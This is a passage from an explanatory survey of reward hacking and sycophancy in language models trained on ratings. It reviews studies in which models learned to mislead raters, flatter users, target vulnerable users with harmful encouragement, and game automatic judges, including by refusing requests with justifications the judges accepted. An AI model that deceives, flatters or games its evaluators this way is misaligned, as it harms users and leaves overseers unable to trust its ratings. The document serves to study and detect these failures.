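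They first reproduced the result of training on the reading task with the general reward model, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published model already chose B for 88.5% of questions before reinforcement learning.

The code turned out to cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages and 86.4% of the shortened validation passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the model's argument but not the passage, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on human judgements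 without being given the passages.

If a policy usually can't find the right answer and its reward model can't check it, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues consider this setup unrealistic, because a developer would normally give both models the necessary information. They also object that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. An appendix to that paper correctly leaves the passage out of the reward models' inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs. The policy received part of the passage, so readers could not have worked out from the appendix what each model's inputs were.

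The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on programming.

#### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer language model that can take in longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose with reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

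Another run kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement in the corrected run. But accuracy no longer fell during training, which means the new model or the new instructions were enough to stop the decline.

Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, so they say this run had none either. That definition is too narrow here. If reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was earning more reward without getting better at the task.

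They didn't repeat the human evaluation, correct the other two settings, or separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

The missing human evaluation matters because 28% of answers in the corrected run were still wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those answers were. If the false-approval rate rose as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, raters would be much less likely to catch any given error. Wrong answers that raters approve would still fall from 24% of all answers to 20%, because there are fewer wrong answers.

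#### The reply, and what remains in doubt

The original authors replied that the restrictions were realistic. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long article either, and that companies with limited computing power also shorten texts during training.

The argument about time is somewhat persuasive for the reward model. But raters in the paper's own experiment could search the passage, and judges in the earlier debate study had a tool that marked genuine quotations, while the reward models had neither. Raters' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

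The control trained on correctness doesn't settle the dispute. It replaced a reward model that wasn't given the passage with a reward based on the known answer, so it removed human weaknesses and missing information at the same time. To separate them, researchers would need to train a policy with a reward model that is trained on human judgements and also given the passage, and then have people judge that policy's wrong answers.

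The bugs affected training, not the human evaluation. The design of the test is sound, and raters did approve more wrong answers from these trained models. It is unclear how much of that rise would occur if the training were built properly. The reading results are weak evidence on this question because the missing passages pushed the policy towards persuasion. The programming results are somewhat stronger evidence, but nobody has corrected and repeated that experiment.

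Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback rewards models for misleading people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong this incentive is when paid raters do the judging.

### Other studies of approval and accuracy

Later work supports the claim that the incentive exists but doesn't establish how large its effect is. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to be objective and two to be flattering, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistants' answers to factual questions, the objective assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

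In one study, 200 participants then discussed policy questions with the assistants, and in another, 198 got feedback from them on emails the participants had written. Participants found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the flattering assistants about the same as the uninstructed one, even though the most flattering assistant and the uninstructed one differed greatly in accuracy.

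A company that trained on these ratings would push its model away from the most accurate assistant. But Naveed and Fain set the styles by instruction, so their study doesn't show how far training would move a model in that direction. They also measured accuracy on different tasks from the ones people rated, so a false-approval rate can't be calculated from the ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) became more common in a test involving a marketplace. These results measure wording and satisfaction, so they don't show how often evaluators mistook a wrong answer for a right one. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have repeated the human evaluation by Wen and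 colleagues with the training bugs fixed.

Such a study would need more wrong answers than the original study had. Detecting a 10-point rise in a false-approval rate near 50% takes about 390 wrong answers from each version, by the sample-size formula given for withdrawal tests. The more accurate the model, the more questions it takes to collect that many. At 72% accuracy it takes about 1,400, and more if both versions must answer the same questions wrong.

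### Comparing the training judge with a stronger judge

Human evaluation is slow, so some developers instead compare scores from two language models. The *training judge* supplies the reward. The *reference judge* is usually a stronger, more expensive model that is not used in training.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method on models that answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. Every 20 training steps, both judges scored the current policy's answers to questions outside the training set. The reference judge cost 20 times as much to run.

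On medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion counted toward the reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the largest model's average reference score late in training was 7 points higher on scientific questions and 2 points higher on medical ones.

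#### Can a fixed bias cause the gap to grow?

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove the divergence. This is correct for constant leniency, because the gap between the judges' scores can't grow if each judge adds a constant amount to every answer's score.

But a judge can also have a fixed preference for some feature, such as bullet points or a confident tone. Let $Q_t$ be the average true quality of the answers after $t$ training steps, and $m_t$ the share of answers with the feature. If the training judge adds $a$ points to those answers and the reference judge adds $b$, their average scores are

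$$T_t = Q_t + a\,m_t, \qquad R_t = Q_t + b\,m_t$$

and the gap is $(a-b)\,m_t$. It grows as the policy uses the feature more often, although neither judge has changed.

The table gives three invented cases in which the share of answers with the feature rises from 10% to 90%.

| Judges' preferences | True quality | Training judge's score | Reference judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge adds 20 points for the feature | 50 to 45 | 52 to 63 | 50 to 45 |
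| Reference judge deducts 20 points for the feature | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 | 48 to 42 |
| Both judges add 20 points for the feature | 50 to 45 | 52 to 63 | 52 to 63 |

The comparison detects exploitation in the first case. In the second it gives a false alarm, because the answers are improving but the reference judge dislikes their style. In the third it misses the problem, because both judges reward the same worthless feature.

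Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created the first case. They gave a training judge a fixed preference, such as a bonus for certain words or for answers that praised themselves, and compared its scores with those of the same judge without the preference. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the preference after 68 to 478 training steps. The biased judge's scores rose while the unbiased judge's scores levelled off or fell.

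Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule out that the reference judge's errors change with the policy. Even a fixed preference in the judge produces such errors, because its effect on the average score depends on what the policy writes. If the judge is a person, the policy could also change their standards by flattering them.

They therefore looked for other signs of exploitation. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a scientific question reached the maximum length. A mere difference in taste between the judges is thus an unlikely explanation.

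A growing gap is also weaker evidence than a falling reference score. If the reference judge is stricter and gives half a point for every point of real improvement, the gap will grow while both scores rise and the answers get better.

#### When the reference judge makes the same mistakes

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clear example of the third case. They trained small judges to imitate a larger reference judge, then used the small judges to train policies. The usual gap appeared with judges that gave a score without reasoning first. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first scored highly with the reference judge too, but they did so by refusing requests and giving justifications that the judges accepted.

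The training judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so the two judges might share weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A small policy trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Choosing a reference judge from another company is therefore sensible but not sufficient. Liu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading the outputs. Evaluators should also read the answers that both judges rate highly.

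Judges can also make the same mistakes because they use the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training judges with a panel of three models from different companies. When the training judge was strong, its scores and the panel's rose together. But judges that rated the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic judges, reports that they did so on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

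Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how many of a policy's new gains were false. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

The rise could have happened without the weak judge becoming easier to fool, because the share of new gains that are false goes up whenever real progress slows. Suppose an answer fails 100 criteria. If the policy learns to meet 20 of them and the judge wrongly credits 10% of the other 80, then 8 of the 28 new gains are false, or 29%. If the policy later learns to meet only 5 out of 100 and the judge still wrongly credits 10% of the other 95, then 9.5 of the 14.5 new gains are false, or 66%.

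A separate medical benchmark gives better evidence that training with the weak judge did harm. The score of the policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. To find out whether the weak judge was making more mistakes, an evaluator would need to measure how often it wrongly approved the same unmet criteria at each stage, much as a study of human raters would compare only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

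## Testing assistants on ratings given at once and after the outcome

People who use an assistant often act on what it tells them, while paid raters only judge its answers. When users rate the assistant at the end of a conversation, they usually don't know yet how its advice will work out, so they rate the benefit they expect. After acting on the advice, they can rate the benefit they received, as far as they can tell. An evaluator can compare the two ratings to find assistants that win approval by raising false hopes.

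### A false assurance in a shop

In this invented example, a customer needs a fridge for a 60 cm gap. Fridge A costs £400 and fits, while Fridge B costs £300 but is too wide. A fridge that fits is worth £500 to the customer, and one that doesn't is worth nothing because the shop accepts no returns. The customer asks an assistant which fridges fit and thinks there is a 95% chance that the answer is right.

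If the assistant truthfully recommends A, the customer expects to gain $0.95 \times 500 - 400 = £75$. If it says both fit, the customer chooses B and expects to gain $0.95 \times 500 - 300 = £175$.

| Assistant's answer | Expected gain | Rating at once | Actual gain | Rating after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A fits | £75 | 4 out of 5 | £100 | 4 out of 5 |
| Both fit | £175 | 5 out of 5 | −£300 | 1 out of 5 |

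Training on the first ratings would teach the assistant to say that both fridges fit, while training on the later ratings would teach it to tell the truth.

A user's immediate rating depends on what the user believes, as does the verdict of a grader who sees only a log. An assistant can therefore raise this rating by changing the user's beliefs, without improving the outcome. The later rating depends on the outcome itself.

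Later ratings also depend on luck. Fridge A may break down after a month, and the customer may blame the assistant. Such bad luck affects honest and dishonest assistants alike, so it adds noise to the comparison but doesn't make it unfair. Like other outcome checks, a later rating can't expose an assistant that behaves well only when it expects a rating.

### Training with simulated hindsight

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of rating as training signals. They trained language models to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and studied shopping in most detail.

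In each shopping conversation, the customer chose one of three versions of a product, such as a television, or bought nothing. Each version had a price and eight features. The assistant could see the full descriptions, but the customer had to ask about them. Some descriptions left a feature unspecified. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

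Liang and colleagues measured the benefit to the customer by *true utility*:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Any other customer scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

Someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose which of two shops had given better service. With immediate feedback, it based its choice only on the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether its purchase met the requirement. With full or "oracle" hindsight, it received all the outcome information. Each assistant learned from 10,000 such comparisons.

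The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Liang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, the same scale as true utility.

| Training feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

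An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, because no customer can score below −1. Nearly all the customers were still very happy with the service. During training with immediate feedback, ratings rose steadily while true utility fell, whereas both rose during training with full hindsight.

The last row suggests the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Liang and colleagues explain that its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant has no incentive to distort its answers. Decoupled approval relies on a similar independence. But the assistant still influences what the customer buys, so it could learn to recommend products whose faults the simulation overlooks. This matters little when the outcome is whether a television has 8K resolution, but could matter a lot for medical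 or career advice.

Partial hindsight also left the assistant a way to mislead people. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. That dishwasher did have adjustable racks, so a customer who learned only about their own purchase would have no reason to complain.

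### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and the rest used the one trained with partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement, chose questions about features and prices from a menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

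| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two assistants' first ratings could easily be due to chance, while their second ratings are more than a point apart. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility (p = 0.47). An evaluator who collected only the first ratings would have concluded that the two assistants were equally good.

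The study used real people, but their needs and purchases were made up. Nobody spent money or waited for a delivery, and the whole session took about five minutes. The customers in training were also simulated. The study therefore shows that people lower their ratings when someone tells them immediately that a purchase has clearly failed. It doesn't test whether they would discover a failure themselves or connect it with advice they received weeks earlier.

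Liang and colleagues also checked how well the simulated customer matched real ones. In all ten scenarios, it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. That is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%.

An evaluator who repeats the study with real purchases should ask some randomly chosen users for the later rating only. People who have already given an assistant five stars may be reluctant to give it one star a week later.

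### Harm that an average hides

Even accurate later ratings can miss harm if the evaluator looks only at their average. Williams and Carroll demonstrated this problem in 2024, when companies were growing interested in training directly on users' feedback. Their main model, Llama-3-8B, is small by current standards.

The researchers collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on the model's conversations, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version. The model had already had safety training and was almost entirely harmless in most of the settings at the start, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, did too.

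In the therapy setting, the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The researchers trained the model on users of whom 2% were vulnerable, then gave it two requests that differed only in the user's character traits. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable user but not in the other. Models also learned to target vulnerable users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

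The following invented figures show what this does to an average.

| Users | Harmful replies, before and after training | Thumbs-up, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (2%) | 1%, 90% | 60%, 95% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 1%, 1% | 80%, 80% |
| All users | 1%, 2.8% | 79.6%, 80.3% |

Judging by the average, the assistant seems slightly more popular, with a small rise in harmful replies. Collecting ratings after the outcome barely helps, because if the vulnerable users came to regret the advice and their approval fell to 10%, average approval would be 78.6%, only one point lower than before training.

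Breaking the results down by type of user reveals the harm, but the evaluator may not know which users are vulnerable. Counting harmful replies for each user can still show that a few people receive most of them. Suppose each user has 20 conversations with one reply each. If every reply had the same 2.8% chance of being harmful, almost nobody would receive ten or more harmful replies. With the figures in the table, the vulnerable users would receive about 18 each. The evaluator could then look for what those users have in common and rerun their requests with that detail changed.

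A breakdown by topic can also help. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to detect *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear, in about 38,000 conversations. It found sycophancy in 9% overall, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was higher when users pushed back against Claude (18%) than when they didn't (9%).

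### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company relies on immediate ratings from real users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI explained how the update passed its tests in a second account, from 2 May.

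Before release, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about its behaviour. The small number of people who used the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

But training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the A/B test would be expected to show more of them whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering. Measuring task performance independently would have required a source other than those ratings.

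The expert testers who felt that something was slightly off came closest to spotting the problem, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the checks OpenAI describes involved asking users later how the model's advice had turned out.

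The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In the first account, it promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, but it didn't explain in either account how it would measure that satisfaction.

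#### Training on hearts

OpenAI gave no figures for how the ratings changed the model, but Meta researchers published figures for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart from the user. They then trained chatbots using that prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight of the prediction, and tested them on real users.

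| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

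Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so a 28% increase adds roughly 280 hearts per million messages. The helpfulness score covers answers whether or not users react to them, but it comes from a reward model that predicts paid annotators' preferences, so it doesn't measure whether users benefited. Han and colleagues call the repeated goodbyes reward hacking and found that the simplest remedy was to put less weight on hearts.

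### Measurements of sycophancy in 2025 and 2026

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

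In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or one that was more willing to disagree. Afterward, those who used the sycophantic assistant were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

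This is strong evidence that immediate ratings favour sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues assigned participants to the assistants at random. But they measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't follow up to see whether participants apologised, how the conflicts ended or what participants thought of the advice a month later.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 real conversations that Claude users had rated. A classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of the flagged conversations than of conversations overall.

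A company's reward model may not share this preference. Sharma and colleagues used a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. The share of potentially harmful replies among those chosen changed little when the model had more to choose from. This reward model would not have pushed an assistant strongly towards or away from such replies.

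Newer models show less sycophancy on the companies' own tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes results from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, in which the faster version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a fixed test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance.

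These are large improvements in what the models say, but automatic graders can miss subtler flattery. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against obvious sycophancy may eventually produce a kind that users don't notice. Anthropic used one copy of Claude to grade answers during training and another Claude model to measure sycophancy in conversations, so both may miss the same things.

### What later ratings miss

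Users can't report outcomes they never see. The customer with the $950 dishwasher doesn't find out about the cheaper one, and someone an assistant talks out of a trip never learns how the trip would have gone. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so an assistant that wrongly told them nothing was suitable would have escaped criticism. For personal advice, even the company may not learn the outcome. Anthropic notes that chat transcripts don't show how people acted afterwards, and suggests interviewing users.

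The evaluator also has to decide how long to wait. Liang and colleagues show that, with a discount factor of $\gamma$ per period, ignoring everything after $N$ periods changes the measured difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{max}-r_{min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{max}$ and $r_{min}$ are the highest and lowest possible benefits in one period. As a share of the largest possible difference, this is $\gamma^{N+1}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 31% after 10 periods and 0.5% after 50.

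Collecting ratings too early can reward harmful advice. In one of Williams and Carroll's settings, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to leave out the risks. The users gave these ratings after acting on the advice but before the harm appeared. Williams and Carroll acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic.

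#### Users whose standards have shifted

An assistant may change the beliefs that a user relies on to judge it. Sharma and colleagues examined rated conversations that contained signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and regretting it, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most users in the latter group still held those beliefs, though some had ended relationships or lost money because of them.

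This contrast comes partly from the method. The classifier often recognised the first kind of harm by the user's regret, and people who express regret tend to give lower ratings. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so some of the believers may have changed their minds later. But a later rating can't expose a false belief that the user still holds, so the evaluator needs an independent check of the facts.

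Continued use is a poor substitute for such a check. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But people who like a chatbot may give hearts and come back whether or not it helps them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were also more willing to return to the sycophantic assistant.

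#### Users who leave

Dissatisfied users may stop using the assistant before anyone asks them for a second rating. Suppose 1,000 people follow an assistant's advice and 600 of them are satisfied with the result. A month later, half of the satisfied people answer a survey, but only a tenth of the dissatisfied people do. The company receives 300 good ratings and 40 bad ones, an approval rate of 88%, although the true rate is 60%.

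The evaluator can't detect this error from the survey answers alone. If all 660 people who didn't answer were dissatisfied, the true rate would be 30%, and if they were all satisfied, it would be 96%. The evaluator can narrow this range by choosing a random sample of users before the outcome is known, paying them to answer, and contacting those who have left. If 90 of 100 people answer and 54 are satisfied, the rate for that sample must lie between 54% and 64%.
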